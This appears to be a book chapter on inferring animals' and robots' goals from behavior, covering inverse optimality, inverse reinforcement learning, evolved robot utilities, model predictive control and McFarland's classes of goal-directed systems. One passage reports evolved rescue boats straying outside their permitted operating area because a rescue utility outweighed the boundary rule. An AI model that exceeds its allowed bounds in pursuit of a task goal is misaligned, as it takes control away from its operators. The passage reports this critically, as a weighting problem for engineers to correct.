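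In the experiments so far, the researcher starts with an idea of what the animal should do. McFarland and Houston described the reverse procedure in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981) and called it inverse optimality. The researcher assumes that the animal is optimizing something, records what it does, and works back to a function that the behavior would optimize.

Grafen leaves the maximized quantity open, as economists do, instead of fixing a Darwinian currency beforehand. Grafen does this because people who study animal welfare want to find out how much a caged mink values play or swimming without first explaining why evolution gave it that preference.

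His model treats behavior as a cycle of bouts that repeats indefinitely. For each activity *a*, *f*ₐ(*t*) is the benefit of doing it for a time *t*, and *g*ₐ(*t*) is the benefit of going without it for a time *t*. *g*ₐ is often negative, since a stomach empties between meals. The activity's benefit rate *b*ₐ is the total benefit of all its bouts and gaps in a cycle, divided by the cycle's length. The animal chooses the sequence and durations that maximize a utility *u*(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ). In his worked example, *u* is the product of one factor for each activity. The factor for resting is 4*b*₃(1 − *b*₃), where *b*₃ is the fraction of time spent at rest, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the mink rests half the time.

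Even in this simple case, inferring an animal's goal from its behavior can mislead. As the mink's ideal intake of food and water rises, the mink keeps resting for exactly half its time until that intake reaches 0.13 in the model's units. Below that point, it has spare time. Eating and drinking as efficiently as possible would leave it with too much food and water, or with more rest than it wants, so its best option is to feed inefficiently. An observer who assumed that mink maximize their rate of intake would conclude that it had failed, although it had achieved the highest utility available.

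Grafen calls the omission of internal states the model's main limitation, though he notes that experimenters often lack information about states or would find it expensive to collect. A measurable state such as hunger ties the model to something besides the choices it is meant to explain. A researcher can withhold food for two more hours, measure how much the deficit has grown, and predict how the animal's choices will shift. A Darwinian currency restricts the model in a different way. If the model specifies in advance that the animal maximizes its expected number of offspring, an animal that wastes chances to breed is evidence against it. If *u* is left open, the researcher can usually find some preference that explains the same behavior. That freedom suits a welfare study, which is trying to discover the preference, but it makes agreement between model and animal much weaker evidence for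 the model.

### How many functions fit

If we can choose any function after seeing the behavior, a perfect fit may have no predictive value. Suppose we list everything a bird did this morning and define a function that scores 1 for exactly that sequence and 0 for any other. The bird maximized this function perfectly, and Richer's dead swift maximizes a similar one by dropping to the ground, but neither function predicts any later behavior.

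Many serious candidates remain even if such tricks are banned. For example, the cost *C* = *h*² + *w*² could be replaced with its square root or its fourth root. The bird's rule keeps *C* as low as possible at every moment, so it keeps both roots as low as possible too. Three birds built to minimize the three functions would therefore eat and drink identically, and no record of ordinary feeding and drinking, however long, could distinguish them. They would differ only when faced with a gamble, such as the earlier choice between a certain hunger of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 6, with no thirst in either case. The first bird prefers the certain option. The bird with the square root is indifferent, because the certain cost and the average cost of the gamble are both 3. The bird with the fourth root gambles, because its certain cost is 1.73 and the gamble's average cost is 1.22.

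The same thing happens in Grafen's example. His mink would behave identically if it added the logarithms of its three factors instead of multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. We therefore cannot tell from the mink's choices whether its needs multiply or add.

An observer also has to separate what the animal prefers from how well it pursues the preference. The bird described earlier, which gives thirst half its proper weight, drinks only when *ws*/2 is larger than *hr*. A second bird that weights thirst correctly but senses water as arriving at half its true rate makes the same choice every time. In McFarland's terms, the first bird has the wrong goal function, while the second has the right one but carries it out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of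 irrational agents* (2018). Without assumptions about how an agent falls short of rationality, neither its behavior nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to recover what it wants.

Uncertainty about the environment adds to the problem. Staddon separates the effect that behavior has on the environment, such as the number of pecks it takes to earn a pellet, from the effect that the environment has on behavior. In the laboratory the experimenter sets the first, so only the second is unknown. In the field, both are often unknown. For instance, predators often take disproportionately many of the common color form of a prey species. A predator that searches at random may do this because it can look out for only one form at a time. But if the forms live in slightly different places, the predator may be searching where there is more to eat. A count of the prey eaten doesn't show whether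 the cause is a limit on perception or a good strategy.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists met the difficulty when they tried to infer what an agent is trying to achieve by watching it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell showed that the answer is not unique even when the observer knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards usually fit as well. To choose among them, Ng and Russell favored small rewards and rewards that make the observed actions much better than the next-best ones. These are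 sensible ways to pick an answer, but they are not evidence that the agent's real reward has those properties.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out what would remove the ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They considered an agent that usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a probability that falls off exponentially as an action gets worse. Its occasional lapses are informative, because they reveal how much better one action is than another. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, then

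λ log π(*a*|*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)] − *V*(*s*).

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, and E[*V*(*s*′)] is the average value of the next state. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and λ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. The observer knows the left-hand side but not *r* or *V*. For any choice of *V*, the equation gives a reward that would produce exactly the observed behavior, so one free number remains for every state.

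An observer can learn more about the reward by watching an agent with the same reward in a second environment, where the same actions lead to different places. The reward must then satisfy both sets of equations, which rules out most of the invented values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments differ enough, the reward is fixed except for a constant added everywhere. Observing the agent under two different discount rates has the same effect. The proof assumes that the observer knows λ, γ and how both environments work, which someone watching a gull is unlikely to know.

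### How a cost function can turn out wrong

Defenders of cost models have a good reply to these objections, and Staddon gave a version of it in 1980. Psychologists define a reinforcer as whatever strengthens the behavior that produces it, and critics complained that this definition makes explanations by reinforcers circular. Staddon answered that the theory also assumes the same reinforcers will work in other situations. An estimate from one situation can therefore be used to make a prediction about the next, and that prediction can be wrong.

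His example is a man who eats Chinese food one day and American food the next. If we say that Chinese food became less rewarding overnight, we could explain a sudden craving for dog food in the same way. If we instead assume that he has fixed preferences in which the two cuisines are imperfect substitutes, we should expect him to switch between them, and those preferences rule out dog food in all but dire circumstances.

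Suppose a dove's cost is *h*ⁿ + *kw*ⁿ, where *h* is hunger, *w* is thirst, and the power *n* and the weight *k* are unknown. If food arrives at rate *r* and water at rate *s*, they attract the bird equally when (*h*/*w*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *ks*/*r*. An experimenter first delivers both at equal rates and finds that the dove is indifferent when its hunger equals its thirst. This means *k* is 1, but *n* could still be any power above 1. She then doubles the rate of water. If the balance moves to *h* = 2*w*, the power is 2, and if it moves only to *h* = 1.41*w*, the power is 3. Both unknowns are now fixed, so she can test the function by tripling the original rate of water. A squared cost predicts a balance at *h* = 3*w*, and a cubed cost predicts one at *h* = 1.73*w*. If the balance is at neither point, both functions are wrong.

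The test depends on measuring *h* and *w* independently of the choices they are supposed to explain, for example by recording how much the dove eats and drinks when food and water are unlimited. Danger also has to be measured independently. A researcher can count hawk attacks in the open and under the bush, then work out how much safety should be worth to a bird at each level of hunger. Adjusting the danger until the model fits shows only that some level of danger would fit.

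Grafen makes a similar demand of studies that treat door weights as prices. If a mink spends a fixed budget of effort, as the economist's consumer spends money, the number of visits through each door times its weight, summed over both doors, should give the same total whatever weights the experimenter sets. A mink that made ten visits through each of two doors of weight 1 would have a budget of 20, and its total should still be 20 after one door's weight is raised to 2. Grafen sees no general reason to expect this, and he asks experimenters to report the totals. The totals matter because welfare researchers had begun to use the economic model to calculate how much utility an animal loses when a price rises, and that calculation can be badly off if the total changes.

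### What a good fit says about the mechanism

A cost function that passes such tests does limit which mechanisms could produce the behavior. If a dove's choices shift as predicted with hunger, thirst and the rate of supply, then something in the dove must be sensitive to all three. Any proposed mechanism that ignores one of them is wrong, but the tests don't establish how the dove combines them.

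A cost function can fit an animal's behavior even if the animal never compares its options. For example, a male stickleback might switch at random between a female and his nest, with a 20 percent chance of leaving the female in any minute and a 10 percent chance of leaving the nest. His visits would average five minutes to the female and ten to the nest, so he would spend a third of his time courting. If a third happens to be the optimal share, a cost model that predicts shares of time will fit him extremely well. Natural selection or experience would only have to set the two probabilities to produce that share.

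Similarly, when pigeons settle on the better key, their behavior doesn't show how they chose it. A pigeon could choose whichever key is more likely to pay off on the next peck, or it could adjust its behavior to maximize its food over the whole session. Staddon notes that both predict the same exclusive choice. He makes a related point about animals that feed in patches. The best time to leave a patch is when the rate of intake there falls below the average for the whole habitat. An ethologist can use this rule to calculate the optimum without assuming that the animal does the same calculation. The animal may leave after going a certain time without finding anything, which comes close to the optimum and takes very little computation.

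This counts both for and against McFarland, because a good fit doesn't show whether the animal represents a goal. A bird that held a description of being fed and watered, and planned the lowest-cost way to reach that state, would take the same path as the bird that compares two products.

The two birds should behave differently when looking ahead helps, as with the puddle that dries up after four minutes. The planner drinks early, while the bird that compares products starts on the seeds. But a bird that has often missed a drink because a puddle dried up could also drink first out of habit. Telling a plan from a habit takes another kind of experiment, such as outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes a reward less wanted, then tests whether the animal still works for it when no reward is given.

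## Robots that choose by cost

An engineer writes a robot's costs into its program, where anyone can check whether the program also contains a goal, whereas an ethologist has to infer a dove's costs from its choices. In their 1993 book, McFarland and Bösser use the example of a household robot that has to fit cleaning dishes, floors and windows around recharging. Each activity has a utility function, and the designer combines these into a single goal function that determines what the robot does next.

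### How the household robot decides

In an example with invented numbers, washing dishes and putting them away count as one job. Each shortfall is scored from 0 (nothing to do) to 10, and the total cost is the sum of the squared shortfalls, as it was for the bird's hunger and thirst. Every chore also drains the battery, adding 0.2 to its shortfall every ten minutes. When the battery's shortfall is 2, this drain raises the total cost at a rate of 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per ten minutes.

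| Activity | Shortfall now | Shortfall removed per ten minutes | Rate at which total cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dishes | 8 | 0.5 | 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 |
| Floors | 6 | 0.5 | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 |
| Windows | 5 | 0.2 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |

The robot starts by washing the dishes. After about 33 minutes, the dishes' shortfall has fallen to 6.4 and the battery's has risen to 2.7. Washing and recharging would now lower the cost equally fast, and from then on recharging is the better choice. But if the family leaves a stack of plates in the sink at that moment and the dishes' shortfall jumps to 9, washing is worth 7.9 and recharging 5.3, so the robot carries on washing without having to revise a plan.

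A robot told to "clean the house" would be a classical planner, and it would recharge only where its plan required it. The new stack of plates would force it to plan again. But a planner told that guests were coming at six could clean the floors in time, whereas the household robot that chooses by cost would not account for the guests unless its designer had made the cost of dirty floors rise during the afternoon.

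### St Johnston's objections

In his Times Higher Education review, St Johnston complained that the book gave no example of a real robot's behavior to support its theory. He also thought the robot's tasks were far too large. "Dishes" is one row in the table, but filling it in requires the robot to count the dirty plates. In 1995 computer vision could not reliably tell plates from other objects in a real kitchen, let alone dirty plates from clean ones. Even recharging required the robot to find its way back to the charger, which was very hard to do reliably. He would have found the design more convincing if the robot had also weighed the cost of getting lost, or of trying to wash paper plates.

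Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so the point about plates is dated, but another of his objections has held up better. If a robot's skills must be very simple, it needs a great many of them, and the goal function was already complicated and slow to compute with four activities. McFarland and Bösser accepted that the robot could consider only a few candidates at a time and proposed a review procedure to narrow the list, but St Johnston noted that they never explained how it could work.

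A computer can easily pick the largest of forty numbers, but writing the function that produces them is hard. The squares in the table are simply added together, whereas real needs interact. For instance, a low battery matters more when the robot is upstairs and the charger is in the kitchen. Any pair of shortfalls may need its own term, and there are 6 pairs among four shortfalls and 780 among forty. The review procedure doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it will strand the robot if it drops recharging from the list at the wrong moment. To shorten the list safely, it needs some information about the costs built in.

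### Evolving the utilities

Wahde, a roboticist at Chalmers University of Technology, argued in *Utility and rational decision-making* that setting utilities by hand becomes unmanageable beyond a few behaviors, because the designer has to judge how useful each one would be in every relevant situation. His utility function method uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. The algorithm starts with random sets of utility functions, tests each set in a simulated robot, and breeds the next generation from the sets that did best, with some random changes.

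The designer has to score only the robot's job. Wahde's *Behavioral organization* (2007) gives the example of a floor sweeper that earns points for each square meter it sweeps and none for recharging. A robot that never recharges soon stops sweeping, so evolution favors utility functions that sometimes rank recharging first.

Evolved robots can dither as the bird did. Suppose the utility of moving is *E*² − 0.5, where *E* is the battery's charge as a fraction of full, and the utility of charging is always 0. The robot stops to charge when *E* falls to 0.71. An instant later the charge is slightly above 0.71, so the robot moves again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Wahde prevents this with an internal variable that jumps from 0 to 1 when charging begins and raises the utility of charging. This has the same effect as the margin that kept the bird at the puddle.

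For one simplified floor sweeper, Wahde could calculate the best utilities exactly. Sweeping takes a while to become productive and later brings diminishing returns, and the battery charges more slowly the emptier it is. With his constants, the robot does best if it goes to recharge when the battery is down to about 61 percent, and under his equations it then returns to work at about 88 percent. Nobody specified either level as a goal. The robot never fully charges its battery, although someone reading the program might think a full charge is its target, because the formula for the utility of charging contains a constant equal to a full battery.

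Wahde's method also suggests how a review procedure could work. One of his simulated guard robots first compares traveling in a straight line, avoiding obstacles and looking after its energy. It compares looking for a charging station with charging only if looking after its energy has the highest utility. A robot with forty skills sorted into eight groups of five would compare eight options and then five. The designer still has to choose the groups, and each group needs a utility that reflects the value of the skills in it.

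Pettersson and Wahde used the method on a simulated hopping robot that had to cross an arena with moving obstacles while keeping its battery charged. The algorithm quickly found good values for 96 parameters, but under realistic physics the robot could not get all the way across. Pettersson and Wahde blamed the separately evolved hopping skills rather than the choice among them. When they simplified the robot to little more than a moving point, it crossed without a collision. This supports St Johnston's complaint about the size of the tasks, since choosing well among skills helps little if the skills are poor.

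Pettersson, Sandholt and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioral Selection Using the Utility Function Method*, found that a guard robot did best with complicated polynomial utility functions, which are more flexible but took the algorithm longer to evolve. Sandholt and Wahde (2004), in *A study of multiple behavior implementations in connection with the utility manifold method*, acknowledged that the method could not yet handle an activity that the robot must resume where it left off, such as washing a half-finished stack of dishes. Wahde (2009), in *A General-Purpose Method for Decision-Making in Autonomous Robots*, later extended the method to choose among cognitive processes as well as movements. In principle, this lets a robot weigh the benefit of stopping to work out where it is, which partly addresses St Johnston's worry about getting lost.

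This evolution has to happen before the robot is deployed. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out that a single robot can't safely learn to manage its energy by trial and error, because a serious enough error would leave it without the energy to try again. In simulation, thousands of robots can run out of energy without stranding a real one.

### Evolved utilities on a river

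In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (2026), Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues tested a related design on real boats. Up to eight small autonomous boats on a river had to reach simulated swimmers. Each boat rated the available headings and speeds in three ways. The first rating favored the heading and speed that a neural network, evolved in simulation, selected for rescues. The other two came from hand-written rules and favored respecting other boats' right of way and staying inside the operating area. The boat multiplied the ratings by fixed weights, added them, and took the heading and speed with the highest total.

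The team's stated goal was to rescue as many swimmers as possible, and training selected networks by the number rescued. On the river, each boat's network received only rough readings of where swimmers and other vessels were, and it returned a heading and a speed without using the number rescued.

In three trials with eight boats and 40 swimmers, the evolved teams reached 36 to 38 swimmers within five minutes. Boats that headed for the middle of the swimmers they could sense reached 36 to 40. The evolved teams traveled 11 to 31 percent less distance, because training had given a boat no credit for a swimmer that another boat would have reached anyway. But in every trial, three or four of the eight evolved boats strayed out of the operating area, because the rescue utility outweighed the rule for staying inside. A person, rather than evolution, had to set that balance, and Gonzalez and colleagues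 suggest giving the rule more weight.

A separate safety filter could override a boat's controls when a crash was imminent, so preventing collisions did not depend on the weights alone. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in rescues can outweigh a collision. The squared cost has a similar weakness at the bird's lethal boundary.

### A cost with a target in it

So far, costs and goals have looked like rival ways to design a robot. Control engineers routinely put both in one formula. To make a machine reach a target without wasting effort, they add up a quadratic cost over successive time steps:

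*J* = Σ [*q*(*x* − *x*∗)² + *ru*²].

Here *x* is the machine's state, *x*∗ is the target, *u* is the effort it applies, and the weights *q* and *r* set how much error and effort matter. The bird's *h*² is the same expression with the target at zero, since *h*² = (*h* − 0)². We therefore can't tell from the formula whether a machine works by cost or by goal, and have to know what it stores and uses while it runs.

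Suppose a cart on a track moves *u* meters at each step, with squared error weighted by *q* = 1 and squared effort by *r* = 2. The best policy is to cover half the remaining distance at each step. From a distance *d*, the first step costs *d*² for the error and 2(*d*/2)² for the effort, or 1.5*d*² in total. Each later step costs a quarter as much as the previous one, so all the steps together cost 2*d*². From 10 meters away, the total is 200, compared with 300 for a single jump and 237.5 for four equal moves.

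To check that halving is the best first move, suppose the cart moves *u* now and halves the distance from then on. The part of the cost it can still affect is 2*u*² + 2(*x* + *u* − *x*∗)², which is smallest when *u* is half the distance, (*x*∗ − *x*)/2.

If the target is at 10 meters, an engineer can do this algebra in advance and give the cart only the resulting rule, *u* = 5 − 0.5*x*. The cart then contains the gain 0.5 and the constant 5, but neither the cost nor the number 10. It stops at 5/0.5 = 10 meters for the same reason that the leaking tank settled at *a*/*k*.

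She could instead give the cart the target, the cost and a model of how it moves. At every step, this cart calculates the lowest-cost series of moves over the next few steps from its current position, then makes only the first. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the calculation adds 2(*x* − *x*∗)² at the end of the look-ahead to represent all later costs, the first move is always half the distance to the target. From zero, both carts go to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If someone pushes them back four meters, both recover in exactly the same way.

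### Moving the target

After the third move, the engineer moves the target to 20 meters.

| Step | Target | Cart with the stored rule | Cart that recalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, then 20 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.38 | 14.38 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.69 | 17.19 |
| 6 | 20 | 9.84 | 18.59 |

The cart with the stored rule keeps moving toward 10 because it has nowhere to enter the new target. The engineer has to derive and install a new rule, *u* = 10 − 0.5*x*. For the other cart, the engineer only has to enter the new value of *x*∗.

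Another cart stores the rule *u* = 0.5(*x*∗ − *x*) and keeps *x*∗ in a separate memory cell. It follows a moved target as well as the cart that recalculates, though it has no cost function and doesn't plan ahead. The engineer can tell the two apart by raising the weight on effort from 2 to 6, which makes it best to cover only a third of the remaining distance at each step. The cart that recalculates slows to this rate, while the cart with the memory cell still covers half. Moving the target therefore shows whether a machine uses its target, but the engineer has to change the weights to find out whether it uses its costs. Outcome devaluation is a similar test for animals.

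A machine can also use a stored target without planning. In the potential field method that Wahde describes in *Behavioral organization*, the robot computes a cost *k*(*x* − *x*g)² for its distance from a goal at *x*g, adds a cost that rises steeply near each obstacle, and always moves in the direction that lowers the total. If a wedge-shaped obstacle stands in the way, the robot moves into the wedge and stays there, with the goal's coordinates still in its memory. The criteria for explicit representation should therefore not depend on how well the system reaches its goal.

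### Legged robots with movable goals

Working robots often combine stored rules with new calculations. Bishop, Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues (2025) controlled a four-legged robot and a humanoid using a quadratic cost on effort and on departures from a reference motion, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control*. They note that the calculation is equivalent to a fixed linear rule as long as the same constraints stay active. When a foot lands or a motor reaches its limit, the constraints change, and the old rule may no longer give the best movement.

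Much of their calculation can also be done in advance. On the humanoid, the slowest step took about 5.9 milliseconds but ran only once, before the robot started walking. The remaining step took about 0.1 milliseconds, and the engineers could change the reference without repeating the slow one. The four-legged robot's reference consisted only of walking in place at a particular spot. When the engineers started it up to 1.7 meters away and turned by as much as 90 degrees, it walked back every time. Its footsteps resulted from trying to reduce the cost, with no separate program to plan them.

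Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, let the user move the goal while the robot walks. The user drags a green sphere on a screen, and the real robot follows it. The user can also change the cost weights as the robot moves, so the controller uses both the target and the costs while it runs. It recalculates the robot's movements about 50 times a second. Between calculations, it corrects them about 300 times a second, using gains from the latest solution. These corrections improved a humanoid's tracking by about 30 percent in one trotting test. If the user drags the sphere just after a calculation, the robot will make about six corrections based on the old position before it uses the new one.

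The distance to the sphere is only one of nine kinds of term in the cost. Others penalize leaning over, losing balance and using too much force. The robot has a stated goal, a position that someone gave it and that it uses, but it weighs progress toward that position against all the other terms. If the quickest way to the sphere would tip the robot over, a large enough weight on the balance term will make it take a slower one.

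## Three ways of reaching a goal, and what counts as representing one

Dragging the green sphere changes a position stored in the legged robot's memory, and the robot walks to the new position. The cart that follows *u* = 5 − 0.5*x* also ends up at a particular place, but nothing in it describes that place. McFarland's *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* captures this difference with three categories: goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed systems.

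A goal-achieving system changes its behavior, for instance by stopping, once it reaches a certain state, but it doesn't have to steer toward that state. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders at random until it bumps into its charger, and then stays there, is goal-achieving. A reader's summary of the book, *Goal attaining systems* (2011), gives a doorbell buzzer and flowers that open in the sun as examples, and adds that the system's recognition of the goal state can be implicit. In an old-fashioned buzzer, an electromagnet pulls on a metal arm until the arm's movement breaks the circuit, and the magnet then releases the arm. "Recognition" here means only that the buzzer's behavior changes when the arm reaches that position.

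A goal-seeking system tends toward a certain state because of how it is built, "without the goal being represented within the system" (McFarland's phrase, repeated in *Guilty Robots*). The usual example is a marble that rolls around in a bowl and settles at the bottom.

In a goal-directed system, an internal representation of the state to be achieved guides the behavior. Someone planning a route to the station has the station in mind before she sets off, and her turns depend on it.

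The categories overlap. A vacuum cleaner that follows a beacon to its charger and switches off there is both goal-seeking and goal-achieving. "Goal-achieving" describes what happens on arrival, while the other two terms describe how the system gets there.

### A bearer and a user

McFarland required an explicit representation to have a physically identifiable bearer, which he also called the token, and an identifiable user of the information it carries. With a shopping list, the bearer is the inked paper and the user is the shopper. He also ruled out information that is merely part of a procedure. Most people can tie their shoelaces but would struggle to describe the knot. Their fingers' routine contains information about the knot, but that information is available only for tying it. A diagram of the knot could help someone tie it, check it or teach it.

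*On representation, goals and cognition* distinguishes information from representation, which requires a user. A car's fuel gauge shows why it matters who the user is. The needle carries information about the fuel level, which the driver uses but the engine of a simple car does not, so the needle represents the fuel level for the driver and not for the car. If an engineer adds a circuit that reads the same signal and limits the car's speed when fuel is low, the car has its own user of that information.

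Markman and Dietrich also include use in their definition. They hold that a representation is, at its core, an internal state carrying information that the system uses "in the furtherance of its goals". McFarland could not adopt this definition without circularity, because we would have to know a system's goals before we could identify its representations, and on his definition we have to identify a representation before we can call the system goal-directed. His own criterion avoids the circle by requiring only a user, but he then needs a way to distinguish using information from merely being affected by something, which is difficult.

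McFarland described the user as "something, most likely someone", but his view must allow a program that reads a number from memory to count as a user. If the user had to be someone, no present-day machine could represent anything for itself without first being shown to have a mind. He can't have meant that, because in an extract from the book on OUPblog he writes that computer scientists have no problem giving a robot explicit representations but find the other aspects of mentality difficult.

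### Asking the designer

A thought experiment in the same extract illustrates Lanz and McFarland's point that agent, designer and observer see a goal differently. A robot sheepdog's overriding rule is to keep the flock together. One day a lame sheep slows the whole flock. The handler wants to leave it behind, so he orders the robot to speed up. The robot does so very slightly, then slows again. He repeats the order and nothing happens. Then the robot suddenly speeds up, abandons the lame sheep and rounds up the others.

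The handler is tempted to say that the robot believed he wanted the lame sheep left out. When he asks the designer, he learns that this model is "a bit more intelligent" than the basic one, which does little to settle whether it had that belief. The designer could give a better answer by saying which mechanism she built. She might have written a rule that drops the slowest sheep after two failed orders, or given the robot a memory in which it records what the handler wants. Either would produce the behavior in the story.

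McFarland's dog, Border, yipped and stared at him when she wanted to be let out. He was as tempted to credit her with some understanding of his cooperation as the handler was to credit the robot. With the robot, there was a designer to ask, but McFarland considers Border's designer to be natural selection.

A designer's testimony has limits too, because she may be wrong about what she has built, so her useful contribution is the wiring diagram. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a tradition in which designers' intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be goal-directed. For example, a weapon might home in on innocent people, whatever its designers intended.

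### A marble, a pill-bug and a missile

The marble comes to rest at the lowest point of the bowl wherever we release it, and it returns there after a nudge. Stopping there does not make it goal-achieving as well, because it passes through the lowest point many times and stops only when friction has used up its energy, not in response to arriving. The curve of the bowl does carry information about where the bottom is, and a surveyor could work it out from measurements near the rim, but neither the marble nor the bowl contains anything that uses such measurements.

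The bird's cost, *h*² + *w*², is also shaped like a bowl, and the bird's choices move it toward the bottom. Unlike the marble, the bird has to spend energy to get there. This difference is important in biology, but it is irrelevant to whether either of them represents the bottom.

Pill-bugs are a more interesting case because they steer. In *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, Staddon explains how they approach a light. A pill-bug turns until its two eyes receive equal stimulation and then walks forward. If θ is the angle between its heading and the light, the difference between the eyes is roughly

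*x* = *A* sin θ,

and the animal turns at a rate proportional to that difference:

dθ/d*t* = −*Bx*.

The animal stops turning when *x* is zero, which leaves it facing the light. (The difference is also zero when it faces directly away, but then any slight wobble makes it turn around.) If an injury lowers the constant *B*, the animal still ends up facing the light, but more slowly.

Experimenters placed pill-bugs at equal distances from two equal lights. The animals often walked toward the dark gap between the lights and turned to one of them only when they got close. An animal that steers by balancing the light reaching its two eyes would do this, but one guided by a representation of being at a light would have little reason to. Some animals that steer by balancing also circle endlessly if an experimenter covers one eye and lights them from above. Such animals are goal-seeking, and they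 reach the light only as a result of the balancing.

Ants and bees can hold a fixed angle to the sun instead of heading straight for it. Staddon gets this from the same equation by adding a constant:

dθ/d*t* = −*Bx* − *C*.

The animal now settles where sin θ = −*C*/(*AB*). This case is harder to classify because *C* resembles a stored goal. Something in the ant must hold it, and changing it changes the heading. On its own, though, *C* is a tendency to keep turning a little, and it fixes a heading only in combination with the rest of the mechanism. If *AB* is 4 and *C* is −1, for example, the ant keeps an angle of about 14 degrees. If its reaction to the difference between its eyes becomes half as strong and *C* stays the same, the angle grows to 30 degrees. *C* is therefore closer to the 5 in the cart's rule than to the sphere's position.

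A heat-seeking missile works much like a pill-bug. Its sensor signal carries information about the target's direction, and its steering uses that information, so by McFarland's criterion the missile may well represent where the target is now. But the state to be achieved is a collision, and nothing in the missile represents that. Similarly, the thirsty bird could represent its lack of water without representing having drunk. The heat-seeking missile is therefore goal-seeking. A missile that stores a building's coordinates and keeps comparing them with its own position is goal-directed. The term "homing missile" covers both designs, so we need to know how a particular missile is guided before we can classify it.

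### Two thermostats

The simplest thermostat contains a strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. The strip bends as the room heats up, and at a certain temperature it pulls away from an electrical contact and cuts off the heating. If the contact is fixed, the metals and the width of the gap determine the cut-off temperature, much as the inflow and the leak determined the depth of the leaking tank. This thermostat is goal-seeking, and it is also goal-achieving because it turns off the heating when the room is warm enough.

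Most room thermostats are hard to classify because they have a dial that moves the contact. The contact's position varies with the temperature the householder wants. She can read that position from the dial without running the heating, and the switch depends on it, so there seem to be both a bearer and a user of a goal representation. But the contact is half of the switch. There is no separate step in which one part reads the setting and another acts on it, and the setting looks a lot like part of a procedure.

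*Goal attaining systems* lists the thermostat as goal-directed and explains that it has feedback control. Feedback can't be what puts it in that category, because the pill-bug has feedback too. The thermostat's adjustable setting is a better reason. *The Things We Do* uses cruise control to explain purposeful behavior. The driver reaches the speed she wants and presses a button, and that speed becomes the system's goal. The system has no such goal before she presses the button, which makes it easier to see the setting as distinct from the machinery that maintains it.

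A digital thermostat explicitly represents its goal if it keeps the number 20 in a memory cell and a circuit compares that number with the reading from a sensor. The cell is the bearer of the representation and the circuit is its user, so the thermostat is goal-directed in McFarland's strict sense. If the screen showed 20 but a metal strip controlled the heating, no part of the thermostat would use the number, and it would represent a goal only for the householder.

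But a programmer could remove the number without changing the temperature of the room, by replacing the comparison with a table that lists "on" for every whole-number reading up to 19 and "off" for every reading from 20 upward. Anyone can work out the target from the table, but the program no longer looks it up, so it has become another version of the cart with the stored rule. Two thermostats that heat a house identically can therefore belong in different categories. McFarland would accept that, since he is classifying mechanisms, but it is less comfortable that such a small edit to a program can change its category.

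### What *Stentor* stores

*Stentor*, the single-celled animal with a series of escape responses, seems to have the goal of reaching clean water. In the leaking-level model from *Utility and rational decision-making*, an irritant of constant strength *X* brings each escape response to a level of *bX*/*a*. The cell keeps feeding as long as all of these levels are below feeding's fixed level, *C*, which means that *X* must be below *aC*/*b* for every response.

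Suppose that for the most sensitive response *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, and that *C* is 0.5. The cell then tolerates an irritant of up to 0.25. That number appears nowhere in the model, and *C* is not a concentration, although an observer could reasonably report that the cell acts to keep the irritant below 0.25. *Stentor* is goal-achieving, because it goes back to feeding once the irritant has faded for long enough. It is also goal-seeking to the extent that its responses tend to end its exposure to the irritant.

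The levels are harder to classify. They carry information about recent irritation, and the choice of response depends on it. But they are quantities in equations that fit the behavior, and McFarland required a bearer that someone could physically identify. We can't conclude from a good fit that the cell contains five separate substances, one for each level. Even if a biologist found them, they would represent how bad the water has been, and *Stentor* would still contain no representation of clean water.

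### Goals defined by persistence

Many philosophers would say that the missile and the pill-bug are directed at something, regardless of what they store. Tugby discusses a tradition, which Nagel called the system-property view, that defines goal-directedness by two features of behavior. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range. A falcon chasing its prey and a heat-seeking missile both have these features.

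In a more recent version of this idea, the property is called implicit goal-directedness, to distinguish it from the explicit kind, which involves a represented goal state. The implicit kind depends only on causes. For example, a hen pecks at a grain of corn, and a mechanical hen that always pecks at the same spot hits a grain that happens to lie there. The two pecks look the same, but if we move the grain, the real hen adjusts and the mechanical one hits bare ground. We can establish this without knowing anything about the hen's brain, so the concept is useful for describing behavior before anyone has worked out the mechanism.

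The pill-bug has an implicit goal without an explicit one. An inventor who spends her life on a perpetual motion machine has an explicit goal but no implicit one, because no process can converge on a state that the laws of physics forbid. Both kinds of goal differ from evolutionary function, which for the light-following plankton is probably escape from predators.

The marble is a problem for any such definition because it too reaches one place by many routes and recovers from a nudge. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and calls the difficulty of telling them apart the equilibrium problem. Nagel added a condition to exclude cases like the marble, but Okasha finds this condition obscure and thinks no version of the theory has succeeded. Requiring the system to spend energy on reaching its end state would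 exclude the marble and the pendulum, but not a refrigerator.

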